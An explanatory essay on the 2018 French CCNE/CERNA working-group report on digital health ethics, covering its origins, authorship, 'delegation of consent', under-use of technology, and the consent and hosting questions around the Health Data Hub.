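# The 2018 French report on the ethics of digital technology in health (CCNE and CERNA)

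## What is the 2018 report, who wrote it and what authority does it have?

On 19 November 2018 a French working group published a hundred-page report on the ethics of digital technology in medicine, the CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018). The full title translates as "Digital technology and health: which ethical issues, for which regulation?" The group dealt mostly with the use of health data and what it called algorithmic medicine, in which software trained on large data sets proposes a diagnosis or treatment. It recommended very little new law on either. The main exception was a principle it called the human guarantee, under which people check what a health algorithm proposes, can give a second opinion and make the final decision.

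Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, presented the text as a report of the CCNE, France's national ethics committee, while noting that a working group had written it. That label is understandable, since the committee commissioned the report and wanted it published, but it is a little misleading because the committee never adopted the report as its own opinion.

### The committee, the law and the consultation

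The CCNE, France's national consultative ethics committee for the life sciences and health, dates from 1983. It has a president and 39 unpaid members, including doctors, scientists, lawyers and philosophers. A 2004 law gives it the job of issuing opinions on ethical problems raised by advances in biology, medicine and health.

The CCNE's opinions are not binding, but they go through a fairly demanding procedure, described in its *Rapport d’activité 2017-2018* (2019). A working group drafts a text, and a technical section of twelve members judges whether it is ready. The full committee then debates the draft, with at least half the members present, and either adopts it or sends it back. The president can call a vote, decided by a majority of those present, and members who disagree can add a dissenting position. The 2018 report went to the committee and the technical section for comment, but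 the full committee never adopted it.

CERNA, which helped with the report, is a commission on research ethics in digital science and technology, attached to Allistene, an alliance of French research organisations. It had already published reports on the ethics of robotics and of machine learning. The CCNE had only recently begun to recruit people with that background.

A revision of France's bioethics law, which governs matters such as embryo research, genetic testing, organ donation and assisted reproduction, prompted the report. Parliament revises the law periodically, most recently on 2 August 2021. The 1994 and 2004 versions called for a review every five years, a deadline Parliament never met, and the 2011 version extended the interval to seven. The 2011 law also required a public consultation, the États généraux de la bioéthique, before any reform and made the CCNE its organiser.

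The CCNE ran its first such consultation in early 2018. It counted 271 regional events with 21,000 participants, about 65,000 contributions to a website, and 154 hearings of associations, learned societies and other organisations. Health data and artificial intelligence were on the programme for the first time. Participants found these subjects technical and discussed them less than others, but expressed clear worries about the misuse of data and the loss of human contact in care. The CCNE conceded that the consultation did not measure French public opinion scientifically.

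### Why the opinion came out before the report

The committee's president, the immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy, set up the group with a letter of 22 March 2018 to its two co-leaders, Claude Kirchner of the computing research institute Inria and David Gruson of the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. Delfraissy mainly wanted a "non-exhaustive" identification of questions and issues, along with some ideas for regulation. He asked for first conclusions by the end of May, so that the full committee could debate them on 14 June, and for the final report at the end of June. But the hearings lasted until 27 June, and the group presented a preliminary report to the committee on 5 and 10 July.

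By then the CCNE was already drafting its position on the whole bioethics law. This position became *Avis 129* (2018), or Opinion 129. The committee adopted it after its plenary session of 18 September and published it on 25 September. It is about 160 pages long, and the chapter on digital technology and health takes up thirteen of them.

The opinion could draw on a report that appeared two months later because the committee had worked from the July version. According to a footnote in the opinion, the group's full report would be available soon. The group took its text back to the technical section on 8 November, and Delfraissy sent a letter of thanks on 16 November. The final version came out on 19 November at a symposium that the CCNE organised with CERNA and the Imagine institute, a research centre for genetic diseases. By then the group knew what the committee had decided, and it added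 a note that one of its recommendations had failed.

Long passages of the report and the opinion are nearly identical, including the definition of digital technology and the sentence that urges "the greatest restraint" in legislating. Three members of the group also sat on the committee. Where the two documents agree, the committee was endorsing the group's earlier reasoning, so their agreement should not be cited as two independent conclusions.

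### What is in it

The report has three parts. The group first describes how quickly digital tools are spreading through medicine, with examples from medical imaging, telemedicine and the operating theatre. It then discusses the ethical issues, and finally the means of regulation, where it makes most of its recommendations. Eleven annexes reprint the mandate, recommendations from other bodies and the list of hearings.

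The group defined "le numérique" (digital technology) broadly, as the sciences, technologies, uses and innovations that come from studying, storing, processing, receiving or transmitting information. Digital technology in health is any computerised process in that field, whether or not it involves artificial intelligence, so it includes both shared electronic records and programs that read scans. A claim in the report about the benefits of "le numérique" may therefore be based on experience with shared records and have little bearing on programs that read scans.

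On artificial intelligence (AI) the group was more careful than many writers of the time. It traced the term to 1956, when it referred to the simulation of human cognitive faculties on computers, and observed that people now use it both loosely, for digital technology in general, and narrowly, for machine learning alone. Early medical decision software applied rules that experts had written down. Machine learning means that a program improves its performance by learning from data, and the group distinguished three forms:

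- In supervised learning, experts label the examples first, for instance clinical cases with a known diagnosis.
- In unsupervised learning, the program receives raw data and sorts it into groups of its own.
- In reinforcement learning, the program acts on its environment and adjusts to the rewards or penalties that follow.

The group added that results from the newer methods are hard to explain and that programs that learn can behave unpredictably. Its later worries about patients and doctors simply accepting an algorithm's proposal make most sense for such software. The glossary also states that general-purpose AI had no realistic application yet, which shows the text's age.

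### Who wrote it and whom they heard

The group had twenty members and two associates. Three members came from the CCNE: Gilles Adda, Cynthia Fleury and Kirchner, who also belonged to CERNA. Four more came from CERNA. Of the remaining thirteen, eight worked in ministries, five of them in the health ministry's directorates. The others included an inspector of social affairs and a vice-president of the Ordre des médecins, the doctors' professional body, but no patient organisation had a seat in the group.

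This composition was unusual for the CCNE, as acknowledged in the annex on membership. It probably made the proposals more practical, but it also meant that health ministry officials helped write advice on how far the state should regulate health technology. That made the advice less independent than the committee claims its opinions are.

The annex lists 29 hearings, held from 16 April to 27 June 2018. Doctors' and hospital bodies are the largest category, including radiologists, a union of private practitioners, the medical deans, cancer centres and the heads of hospital medical committees. The five companies are the consultancies McKinsey and Capgemini, the telecoms subsidiary Orange Healthcare, and two smaller health data firms. Three organisations represented patients and disabled people: the federation France Assos Santé, the kidney patients' association Renaloo, and Handidactique.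 The national data protection authority, the CNIL, is not on the list, although the group used its 2017 report on algorithms. The group also attended some of the CCNE's own hearings. It proposed some of the 29 hearings itself, and interested parties requested others.

These hearings seem a fair source for what people inside the health system were seeing, including where hospitals lacked usable data, how radiologists expected their work to change, and what medical students were not learning. They are much weaker evidence of what patients in general would accept or what regulation costs. For example, the group argued that legislating too early would make innovation more expensive and drive French innovators abroad, citing the hearing of Olivier Amédée-Manesme, the director of Paris BioTech (whose name is missing from the annex). His testimony shows that people close to start-ups had this worry,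 but it would take data on firms and rules to show that the worry was justified. Several of the other witnesses also had commercial interests.

The membership list gives Gruson's affiliation only as the Cour des comptes, but he was also the founder of Ethik IA, an initiative of academics and health professionals that campaigned for a particular way of regulating AI in medicine. The group that wrote the report openly used Ethik IA's work. It named the initiative among its sources, heard one of the initiative's members and reprinted its five "keys" for regulation in an annex. Gruson was also open about the connection. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. David Gruson* (2018), he spoke on behalf of Ethik IA, mentioned that he had co-led the CCNE's group, and told deputies that the committee had taken up two of the initiative's legislative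 proposals in Opinion 129.

None of this makes the proposals wrong, but the group's support for the human guarantee adds little independent weight because one of the group's two leaders had founded the initiative that proposed it. The committee's adoption of the idea in September carries more weight.

### What the committee took and what it refused

Most of the group's recommendations made it into Opinion 129. The CCNE agreed that:

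- restraint in new legislation should be a priority, and too little use of digital tools in care is itself an ethical problem;
- the bioethics law should include a human guarantee;
- patients should know in advance when an algorithm helps to decide their care;
- France should have a secure national platform for health data;
- non-binding standards should do most of the regulating, perhaps under the Haute Autorité de Santé, the national health authority;
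- a special compensation scheme for harm from digital devices could wait.

The committee repeated the group's warning that algorithms could deprive patients of a say in their treatment, but left out the phrase "delegation of consent". It also gave more prominence to people who have no access to digital tools, including many of the elderly, and made their protection one of its six main proposals in this field.

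The main proposal the group rejected was for a new national ethics committee for digital technology and AI, separate from the CCNE but modelled on it. The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani had proposed it in his March 2018 report to the government on AI strategy. The group instead wanted the CCNE itself to become a general "Comité National d'Éthique", with digital expertise on an equal footing with the life sciences. It considered the word "consultative" meaningless and wanted to drop it from the name. The new body could take questions on self-driving cars, digital tools in schools or lethal autonomous weapons, and might later add environmental science.

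The group argued that a separate committee would cut the ethics of digital technology off from the fields where people use the technology. It asked how anyone could regulate digital technology in general without drawing on what medicine had learned from robots, or from the role of social networks in prevention.

This is a good reason to involve health experts in questions about health software, but a much weaker reason to refer autonomous weapons to a committee of doctors and biologists, even an enlarged one. Villani had also anticipated part of the objection by suggesting that the two committees could share a few members and issue joint opinions where their subjects overlapped, such as on AI processing of health data. The group itself was fair evidence that two separate bodies can work together.

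The CCNE chose something closer to Villani's plan. In Opinion 129 it offered to help start a specialised committee, provisionally called the "CCNE-numérique", and to house it at first, while keeping questions about digital health for itself. In the same opinion it suggested widening its own mission to cover the effects on health of advances in any other field, and Parliament included this in the 2021 law. But it declined responsibility for digital questions unrelated to health.

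According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy* (2019), the committee's president, Delfraissy, told deputies in January 2019 that hosting the new body for a while was a compromise. He said members remained very divided between a series of specialised committees and a single one for everything, and admitted that he did not yet know which was right.

In December 2019 the CCNE launched a pilot committee for digital ethics, directed by Kirchner. The two committees later published joint opinions on AI in medical diagnosis and on health data platforms, much as Villani had imagined. In 2024 the government replaced the pilot with a permanent body, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), which is separate from the CCNE and, as its name indicates, still consultative.

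## What did the report think could go wrong with algorithmic medicine, and with doing without it?

The working group had two worries about algorithmic medicine. One was that patients would in practice lose their say in treatment decisions, which it called "delegation of consent". The other was that doctors would too readily apply results from large groups to individual patients. It also argued, more forcefully, that French medicine was already failing patients by using too little digital technology. Both worries are well founded. The argument about under-use is sound for some tools, but the group's main example does not support it well.

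### Delegation of consent

French doctors already need a patient's free and informed consent before treatment. The CCNE's working group did not expect algorithms to change that rule, but it worried that consent would mean less once software had a good record. If a program's proposals have worked out well for several years, the doctor has good reason to follow them and may fear blame for departing from them. A patient who is told that the best available tool recommends a treatment has little basis for refusing it. The patient still consents, but the treatment has more or less been decided before the doctor and patient discuss it.

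The word "delegation" is slightly misleading here, because the patient never decides to hand the choice to anyone. Participants in the 2018 public consultation had described the same fear more plainly. They worried that the digital tool would impose medical decisions and that doctors and patients would no longer discuss them.

The group acknowledged in a footnote that the problem was not entirely new. Clinical guidelines and protocols also give doctors ready-made, evidence-based answers, and the American physician David Eddy worked out principles for handling them around 1990. He distinguished between standards, guidelines and options, according to how well doctors know a treatment's outcomes and how far patients agree about them. A firm rule is fine where nearly all patients would want the same thing, but the choice should stay open where they differ. The group took from Eddy the need to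 allow for uncertainty and differing patient preferences, and noted that both ideas had become part of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient compare the options together.

This precedent weakens the group's claim that delegation of consent is specific to algorithms. It is also encouraging, because medicine has some decades of experience with the problem. The main difference is probably that a doctor can read a guideline and check its reasons, whereas machine learning results are often hard to explain.

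### The individual case

Epidemiologists have always had to ask how far a result from a population applies to an individual. The group thought algorithms would raise this question on a scale probably never seen before, because they calculate probabilities from huge data sets and their users may take the results as universally valid. A model can leave out some of a patient's characteristics or preferences.

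Doctors without algorithms also reason from groups of patients, usually smaller and less well recorded ones. A program trained on millions of records might compare a patient with people of the same age who have the same combination of illnesses, which is more individual than a guideline written for the average adult. The working group also expected large data sets to help researchers move towards "personalised" medicine. Its worry is therefore a reason to check what a given model leaves out, rather than to think that algorithms are generally worse than doctors at individual cases. More data can help with missing characteristics, but someone usually has to ask patients about their preferences.

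### An illustration

The following example is invented and does not come from the group. An algorithm compares two treatments for a serious illness. With treatment A, 80% of patients survive for five years, but the side effects are severe and lasting. With treatment B, 75% survive and the side effects are few. The algorithm ranks A first.

1. The percentages describe groups: among 100 similar patients, five more survive with A. If this patient has a heart condition that the training data rarely recorded, her own chance with A may be well below 80%. This is neglect of the individual case.
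2. The algorithm ranks the treatments by survival alone. Whether five more survivors in 100 are worth the side effects is a value judgement, and nobody has asked the patient for hers. This is also neglect of the individual case, but what is missing is a preference and not a medical fact.
3. The doctor tells her that the software recommends A and barely mentions B, and she agrees. This is delegation of consent.
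4. If the doctor had instead shown her both options with their figures, she would have chosen B, because she cares a great deal about living without those side effects.

Her choice is reasonable even if the survival figures are exactly right for her. If survival with few side effects counts as 1, death as 0, and survival with A's side effects as *q*, then A is worth 0.80 × *q* to her and B is worth 0.75. B is therefore better for her when *q* is below about 0.94, meaning that A's side effects would take away more than about 6% of the value of surviving. Another patient, who wants above all to see a child grow up, might put *q* very close to 1 and choose A. The algorithm can therefore rank the treatments wrongly for one of them even if it is right about survival.

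### The tools for consent

The group considered existing consent law adequate but wanted practical tools to make it work, most of which it took from Ethik IA's list of "keys". It said doctors should tell patients beforehand that they are using an algorithm, a duty that Parliament wrote into law in 2021. France's Constitutional Council had ruled in 2018 that the administration must inform people when it bases an individual decision on an algorithm, and it seemed consistent to the group to expect the same of doctors.

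The other tools were:

- more use of the "trusted person", someone whom a patient names to give support and to speak for the patient if necessary;
- consent in stages, so that patients do not have to agree to everything at once;
- consent in advance to a set of possible treatments;
- stronger protection for vulnerable people.

Jacques Lucas, a vice-president of the doctors' Ordre and a member of the group, wanted medical training to cover the subject too. Lucas (2018) wrote in *Ethique du numérique en santé* that consent is valid only with clear, honest and appropriate information.

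In another footnote, the group warned against splitting consent into too many requests, one for each digital device. Patients already have a right to know about everything that a decision about them is based on, including the algorithm. The warning is sensible, since a patient who faces ten forms is unlikely to read any of them carefully. But it is in some tension with consent in stages, and the group did not suggest how many stages would be too many.

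These tools also seem unlikely to do much about delegation of consent. In the illustration, the patient could know that an algorithm was involved and still never hear about B. Advance consent to a set of treatments could even make the problem worse, because she would be agreeing before she knew what the software would propose. It would help her most to see the alternatives, their figures and the criterion used to rank them. None of the listed tools requires anyone to show her these, though a trusted person might at least ask for them.

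### What patient representatives said in 2018 and 2026

The patients' federation France Assos Santé gave the group a written contribution in 2018 that rejected both fear of AI and excessive hope in it. The federation's priority was to keep rebalancing the relationship between patients and professionals. It feared that algorithms would handle patients' preferences and the psychological side of illness badly or not at all, which would increase doctors' power over patients in a new way. The group quoted this passage at length and seems to have based much of its account of delegation on it.

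The federation returned to the subject during the 2026 États généraux. France Assos Santé's *Carnet de bord des participations en région* (2026) describes a round table in Bordeaux on 17 March, where Louise Guillanton spoke for the Nouvelle-Aquitaine branch. Her remarks are a regional contribution, not a national position, but they show how the concern has developed. She asked what would remain of patients' capacity to consent once an AI recommends a treatment "at 99%". She also thought opaque algorithms might tempt professionals to think less critically. The branch considered the duty to inform patients a first but insufficient safeguard.

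The answer to the 99% question depends on what the number measures. If it is the probability that A gives the best chance of survival, the patient in the illustration still has the same reason to choose B, though she would need some confidence to say so to a doctor with that figure on the screen.

Guillanton also said that AI might free doctors from paperwork and give them more time for shared decisions, but that patients gain nothing if the doctors then have to fit in more appointments. At the same event, a body representing health professionals presented a regional study, which found that independent doctors mainly use AI to write up consultations. A paediatrician who uses such software every day reported that it had once added cancer of the uterus to a child's medical history. The group's two worries don't quite cover an error like that, which enters the record before anyone proposes a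 treatment.

The federation criticized digital medicine, but at its 2018 hearing it also insisted strongly that the health system should make wider use of data. The group drew on this for its argument about under-use.

### The argument that too little technology is unethical

The group claimed that insufficient use of digital technology was causing "unethical situations" on a large scale, in patient care, in research and in the management of the health system. It argued that France had health databases with exceptionally wide coverage but lagged behind the leading countries in using them. Pascal Jacob, the president of the disability organisation Handidactique, told the group that health and social services kept separate records, often in systems that could not exchange information. The head of Hevaweb, a health data company, described how data could reveal inappropriate care, although he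 had a commercial interest in saying so.

In principle this is a good argument. A patient who suffers because a hospital could not find her records does not suffer less because the harm came from inaction. Ethics committees can easily overlook such harms, because they usually hear about a technology when someone proposes to introduce it. The group also used this claim as its first reason for legislating as little as possible.

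However, the argument depends on showing that more technology would have prevented the harm. The group's examples also mostly concern shared records and management data, not algorithms that propose treatments.

### Was missing data the problem in kidney care?

The most detailed example is end-stage kidney failure. Patients need a transplant or dialysis, which cleans the blood artificially. Most dialysis patients go to a specialised centre or unit three times a week, but some can treat themselves at home, for instance with peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter. The group argued that the way France paid for this care discouraged prevention, home dialysis and transplants. It thought wider use of data would probably have exposed the problem earlier.

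The group acknowledged that the national audit court, the Cour des comptes, had identified the funding fault three years earlier. *L'insuffisance rénale chronique terminale* (2015), the court's report, explains that when France moved to payment by activity, the new dialysis tariffs copied the average of the old daily prices. This made treatment in fully staffed hospital centres very profitable and left the alternatives financially uncertain. Doctors had a similar incentive, since kidney specialists earned nearly 80% of their fees from dialysis sessions, mostly in those centres, at almost €6,000 per patient per year.

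| Treatment | Annual cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Haemodialysis in a fully staffed centre | €87,036 |
| Peritoneal dialysis without assistance | €53,028 |
| Transplant, first year | €53,273 |
| Transplant, each later year | €13,536 |

The authorities also knew much of this before 2015. A government programme for 2002–2004 had promoted peritoneal dialysis, and a 2003 survey by the national health insurer suggested that it could suit nearly 40% of patients. The national health authority (HAS)'s 2014 economic evaluation, *Évaluation médico-économique des stratégies de prise en charge de l'insuffisance rénale chronique*, could use a register that counted 73,491 patients on dialysis or with a transplant at the end of 2012. The register also showed large regional differences, with 63% of dialysis patients on the transplant waiting list in Franche-Comté and 30% in Nord-Pas-de-Calais.

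Some data were missing, and this is the best evidence for the group's view. France had no national register of these patients until 2002, and the register didn't cover every region until 2013, nine years late. It published figures by region, not by centre, so outsiders couldn't compare centres. For-profit clinics refused to supply their costs, so the officials who set the tariffs had only a very small sample.

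But these gaps had little to do with a lack of technology. According to the Cour des comptes, hiding the figures for each centre seems to have been necessary to get centres and specialists to join the register. The court also attributed the register's slow growth partly to its reliance on voluntary agreements instead of regulation. A legal obligation might have made the clinics disclose their figures, and better software would not have. Yet the group used the case to support restraint in legislation.

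Later events point the same way. In March 2026 IGAS, the government's social affairs inspectorate, reviewed kidney care in *Mieux prévenir, mieux dépister et mieux prendre en charge la maladie rénale* (Djataou, Baqué and colleagues, 2026). It reported that the government had postponed a new funding model for dialysis from January 2026 to January 2027. The more independent forms of dialysis remained rare by European standards, and the number of transplants had grown by only 3% between 2019 and 2024. The fault therefore persisted more than a decade after the audit court described it. The inspectors recommended that regional health agencies monitor each centre with indicators such as the share of patients not on the transplant list. The group wanted this kind of data use, and it could well help to find centres with unusual practices. But the main obstacle seems to have been the incentives and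 the slowness of reform.

### A better example: breast cancer screening

The argument against under-use is much stronger where researchers have tested a particular tool against ordinary care. On AI in mammography, the group could say in 2018 only that a French company, Therapixel, had done well in international competitions. A large randomised trial in Sweden has since compared screening with and without AI in about 106,000 women. In one arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores.

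Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news site ecancer.

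The trial directly compares patients who had the technology with patients who did not, a comparison missing from the kidney case. It does not show that fewer women will die, and some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Even so, a health system that could offer this kind of screening would need a good reason not to. The result does not apply to software that ranks treatments, where patients' preferences matter much more, and it does not justify a general presumption in favour of digital technology ("le numérique").

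### Unequal access and ways around the health system

More digital care can also leave some people worse off. The group cited warnings from the data protection authority about bias and exclusion, and from the doctors' Ordre about areas without fast internet, particularly the overseas departments. Lucas wanted the state to guarantee access everywhere and for every user, and opposed selecting patients according to their means. The group itself concluded only that digital technology might reduce health inequalities or widen them, and that the authorities should therefore monitor its spread.

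The report was similarly cautious about patients who use digital tools to bypass the health system. Online information can make them more independent, but it can also mislead them. Remote consultations that public insurance does not cover could create a second, faster route to care for those who can pay. Sites where patients rate their doctors make the profession more transparent but also unsettle it. The report again mainly recommended careful observation. At the Bordeaux round table in 2026, speakers still discussed misuse of AI mostly as something patients do, for example when they consult a diagnostic tool before an appointment. France Assos Santé objected that professionals' misuse received far less attention.

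In Opinion 129, the CCNE gave more weight to people without digital access, which is an important correction to the under-use argument. If a hospital moves its appointments and test results online, patients who cannot use the new system may find care harder to get than before, even while the average patient benefits.

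## How did the report propose to protect health data and still share them?

Because the working group argued against under-use, it had to support sharing health records much more widely. Doctors and insurers collect most of these records for care and reimbursement. Reusing them for another purpose, such as research, is called secondary use. The group supported a secure national platform for such reuse. It also wanted patients to agree in advance to a broad range of research, with little freedom to withdraw later. It had a good statistical reason for limiting withdrawal, but the limit is hard to reconcile with European law if consent is the legal basis for the research. France and the European Union have since relied more on a right to object.

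### What insurers might do with the data

The patients' federation France Assos Santé raised the most concrete fear about confidentiality, that insurers who knew their customers' illnesses would sort them by risk and adjust their terms. It told the CCNE's working group that public insurance left patients to pay 20% of hospital costs, 30% of a consultation and close to 45% of everyday care overall. Complementary insurance covers much of this. French law bans discrimination on grounds of health but exempts personal insurance, including complementary cover.

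The law already set some limits. The public health code forbids insurers to use the SNDS, the national health data system built largely from reimbursement claims and hospital records, for this purpose. Since 2002, there has also been a tax exemption for "solidarity" contracts, which involve no medical selection and whose premiums don't change with the customer's health. Mutual insurers must offer such contracts, and most contracts from other insurers also qualify.

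These protections are fairly strong, but they leave gaps. The ban covers the SNDS but not, for instance, what insurers learn from their own files. Borrowers are also exposed. The group said that AERAS, a scheme to help people with health problems get credit, had not done enough to reduce selection by health, and that wider use of data could make selection worse. The federation wanted the bioethics law to address this. The group suggested quality certification as an alternative, with patients' representatives helping to run it. Unless the law required it, a certificate would probably do little to restrain a company that gains by turning away sick customers.

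The group did not want to reopen data protection law. France had just adapted its legislation to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

### How long researchers waited

Yvanie Caillé, director of the national health data institute (INDS), gave the group figures on access to health data. Under a procedure opened in August 2017, the median time from a request to the institute to authorisation by the CNIL, the data protection authority, was 70 working days, or about 14 weeks. Before then, it could take 18 to 24 months. Researchers had filed about 300 requests, most of them academic, and very few concerned machine learning.

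The procedure had almost certainly become faster, but it is unclear by how much, because the new figure is a median and the old one may describe only the slower cases. The group also gave no figure for how long researchers waited to receive the data after authorisation.

### Two ways to fill a national platform

President Emmanuel Macron had announced a national "hub" for health data after Cédric Villani's report in March 2018. The project became the Health Data Hub. The group thought it could combine protection with sharing, provided that clear principles governed its data supply, security and use. It described two ways of supplying the data:

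- Patients could give informed consent case by case to the secondary sharing of their data.
- The platform could rely on broad consent, or even presumed consent, when the use was in the public interest. Presumed consent means that researchers may use the data unless the person objects.

The group did not formally choose between them, but it clearly leaned towards the second. It cited two health lawyers, Anne Laude and Lydia Morlet, to support the view that the platform could hardly work without some allowance for the public interest. It also wanted professionals and patients' representatives to take part in supervision, and raised the possibility of opening some private companies' data sets in the public interest.

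The group modeled presumed consent on organ donation, where French law treats people as donors after death unless they have refused. Parliament therefore already accepts such a default when other people stand to benefit greatly, and copying a record takes nothing from the patient's body. But living patients could lose access to insurance or credit if their data are shared, a risk that dead donors don't face. Researchers may also reuse a record for decades in ways nobody foresaw, whereas surgeons use an organ once, for a purpose everyone understands. The analogy therefore supports having a default but gives little guidance on which uses the default should cover.

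The group left this choice to Parliament. If politicians wanted presumed consent, they would have to set out in law how the platform obtained its data.

### Why withdrawal can distort a study

For research, the group proposed that investigators ask for consent to reuse data before a trial or long-term study begins, on a separate form from the one for taking part. This consent should cover all later medical and health research that the appropriate ethics committees approve. Participants could withdraw it only for legitimate reasons. For records from ordinary care, patients should give consent before treatment, so that their satisfaction with the result does not influence their decision.

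The reason is that withdrawing data can bias a trial's results. Suppose 100 patients receive a new drug and 100 controls do not. Twenty treated patients and ten controls suffer a particular harm, so the drug raises the risk of that harm by 10 percentage points. Ten of the harmed treated patients are angry and withdraw their data, and another team then reanalyses the trial.

| Data available | Harm among treated patients | Harm among controls | Excess harm |
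|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 points |
| Ten harmed treated patients withdraw | 10 of 90 (11.1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.1 points |
| Ten treated patients withdraw, of whom two were harmed | 18 of 90 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 points |

The drug now looks almost harmless. The error arises because the harmed patients were more likely to leave. The last row shows that losing ten patients does not cause it alone. Counting the withdrawals helps only a little. If the second team knows that ten treated patients left but not what happened to them, the original harm rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

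So the group was right about the statistics. Asking for consent before treatment avoids this problem because nobody yet knows who will be harmed, but the sample may still be unrepresentative because some kinds of people may refuse more often than others. Patients also have to decide when they most need the doctor's help. The group had imagined a patient wondering whether she would receive the same care if she refused, and having to sign a form before treatment makes that worry more pressing.

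### Does the GDPR allow the limit?

When consent is the legal basis for using the data, the GDPR requires it to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. Silence does not count as consent, so "presumed consent" does not meet the regulation's definition. Broad consent is less clear-cut, because the regulation's preamble allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research when researchers cannot yet specify every purpose.

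Research need not rest on consent, because the GDPR also permits the use of health data for scientific research and for tasks in the public interest, with safeguards. People can then usually object on grounds relating to their own situation, though public-interest research can sometimes override their objection. This is quite close to the group's "legitimate reasons". Researchers can also refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair their work, and withdrawing consent does not make earlier analyses unlawful.

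This reply justifies most of the proposal, but not its use of the word "consent". A patient who signs a consent form will reasonably expect that she can change her mind. If she can do so only for reasons that someone else accepts, it would be more honest to tell her that the law permits the research and explain how she can object.

### Telling patients how, but not why

The group wanted patients to know how their data would be shared, including who controlled access and whether researchers had removed names. It considered this more useful than telling them who would receive the data and for which study, since nobody can list future studies in advance. In support, it wrote that 93% of patients understood the benefit of sharing.

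*Clinical Trial Participants’ Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing* (Mello, Lieou and Goodman, 2018) surveyed 771 people from 119 trials at three American medical centres. The 93% figure was actually the share who said they were very or somewhat likely to let scientists in universities and other non-profit organisations use their own trial data, with identifying details removed. In answer to a separate question, 82% said the benefits of data sharing outweighed the negative aspects.

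The respondents also differed from typical patients. More than 94% reported a good experience of their trial, and Mello and colleagues acknowledged that people who join trials may be those least bothered by sharing data. Earlier surveys on medical records and tissue samples had often found less willingness to share. The result is therefore encouraging for reusing trial data, but it is weak support for taking data from everyone who sees a doctor.

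Even a few refusals could change a study's result. In the survey, 4% of respondents said they were unlikely to share with non-profit scientists. If four treated patients withdrew from the invented trial and all four had been harmed, the measured excess of harm would fall from 10 percentage points to 6.7.

The survey supports leaving out the exact purpose, since willingness varied little between uses, except for lawsuits. Leaving out the recipient is harder to defend, because willingness fell to 82% when the recipients were scientists in companies. In another survey, *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, researchers asked how concerned people would be if they learned that data from their study were being shared. The most common answer, from 29.7%, was that it depended on who received the data. A sharing plan could at least name the types of organisation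 that may apply.

### Removing names is not enough

Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of a name. Someone who holds the key can reverse the process, so the data remain personal data under the GDPR. Anonymised data can no longer be traced to a person by any reasonably likely means, so the GDPR does not apply and researchers can publish them freely.

The group thought true anonymity was difficult or even impossible to achieve in practice, because outsiders can combine data sets. A record without a name may still give a patient's age, a rare diagnosis and the date of a hospital stay. A colleague may know all three, or a local newspaper may have reported them. Removing such details protects the patient but can make the data useless for research, for instance if the side effect under study is among them.

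The group therefore asked for standard anonymisation procedures that preserve as much content as possible, a ban on any attempt at re-identification, and controlled access wherever a risk remained. The ban gives honest institutions a clear rule and allows violators to be punished, but it will not stop someone who steals the data. Controlled access probably protects the data more, because it limits who can attempt re-identification and leaves a record of what they did.

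### The committee moves towards later control

The CCNE was preparing its own opinion on large data sets at the same time, and published it as Opinion 130, *Données massives et santé*, on 29 May 2019. The committee observed that prior consent becomes less meaningful when it is unclear how data will be used and people cannot follow the analysis. It noted that the GDPR allows other protections for reuse in the general interest, and described a gradual move from individual control beforehand to checks afterwards.

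The working group broadly took this approach, but the committee put more weight on what institutions owe in return, including fair information, transparency and commitments that outsiders can verify. It made an exception for genomic data, for which it wanted to keep requiring express consent, because such data can identify a person and reveal risks to relatives. It also warned that combining data could produce profiles that stigmatise people or groups. The CCNE discussed that danger again in Opinion 151, *Tenir compte des origines des patients dans les données de santé* (June 2026).

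*Health data platforms* (2023), by the CCNE and the pilot digital ethics committee (CNPEN), discussed consent in more detail. The two committees noted that people who give broad consent may forget it. In one follow-up of a British genome project that used broad consent, 20% of the cancer participants questioned could not remember what they had decided about secondary findings. The committees preferred dynamic consent, in which people receive news of projects through an online platform and can change their choices. They admitted that this costs money, tires people with repeated requests and may exclude those without digital skills.

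Dynamic consent respects patients' choices better than the 2018 proposal does, but it does not reduce withdrawal bias, because a patient harmed by a drug could withdraw with a click.

The joint opinion also described the rule already in force for the SNDS. People can object to research use of their data, but not to uses that public bodies need for tasks such as monitoring an epidemic. The weakness of such a system is that people who don't object may simply be unaware of it. When France began to create personal online health records automatically, 98% of insured people soon had one, but by February 2023 they had activated only 7.92 million accounts. These records are mainly for care, but the same caution applies to research.

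### The Health Data Hub and its host

Parliament created the Health Data Hub in a health system law of 24 July 2019, without waiting for the bioethics law. The longest dispute about the hub was over whose computers would hold the data, a question the working group had barely considered.

Marchandon reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2019 without a competitive tender. American law can require a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad, so the CNIL refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full national data set. The health minister, Olivier Véran, promised in 2020 to find a new solution within 18 months. He did not, as a deputy complained in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale. The deputy also objected that in December 2023 the CNIL had accepted Microsoft as a host for health insurance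 data.

A 2024 law then required operators that handle sensitive data to use cloud providers protected from access under non-European law. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* gave summer 2026 as the target for the new host to be operational. Only on 23 April 2026 did the Health Data Hub announce, in *La Plateforme des données de santé engage sa migration* (2026), that it had chosen the French company Scaleway after a selection with more than 350 technical requirements. The Hub expected to begin managing its own copy of the main SNDS database between the end of 2026 and early 2027, and said this would greatly ease access.

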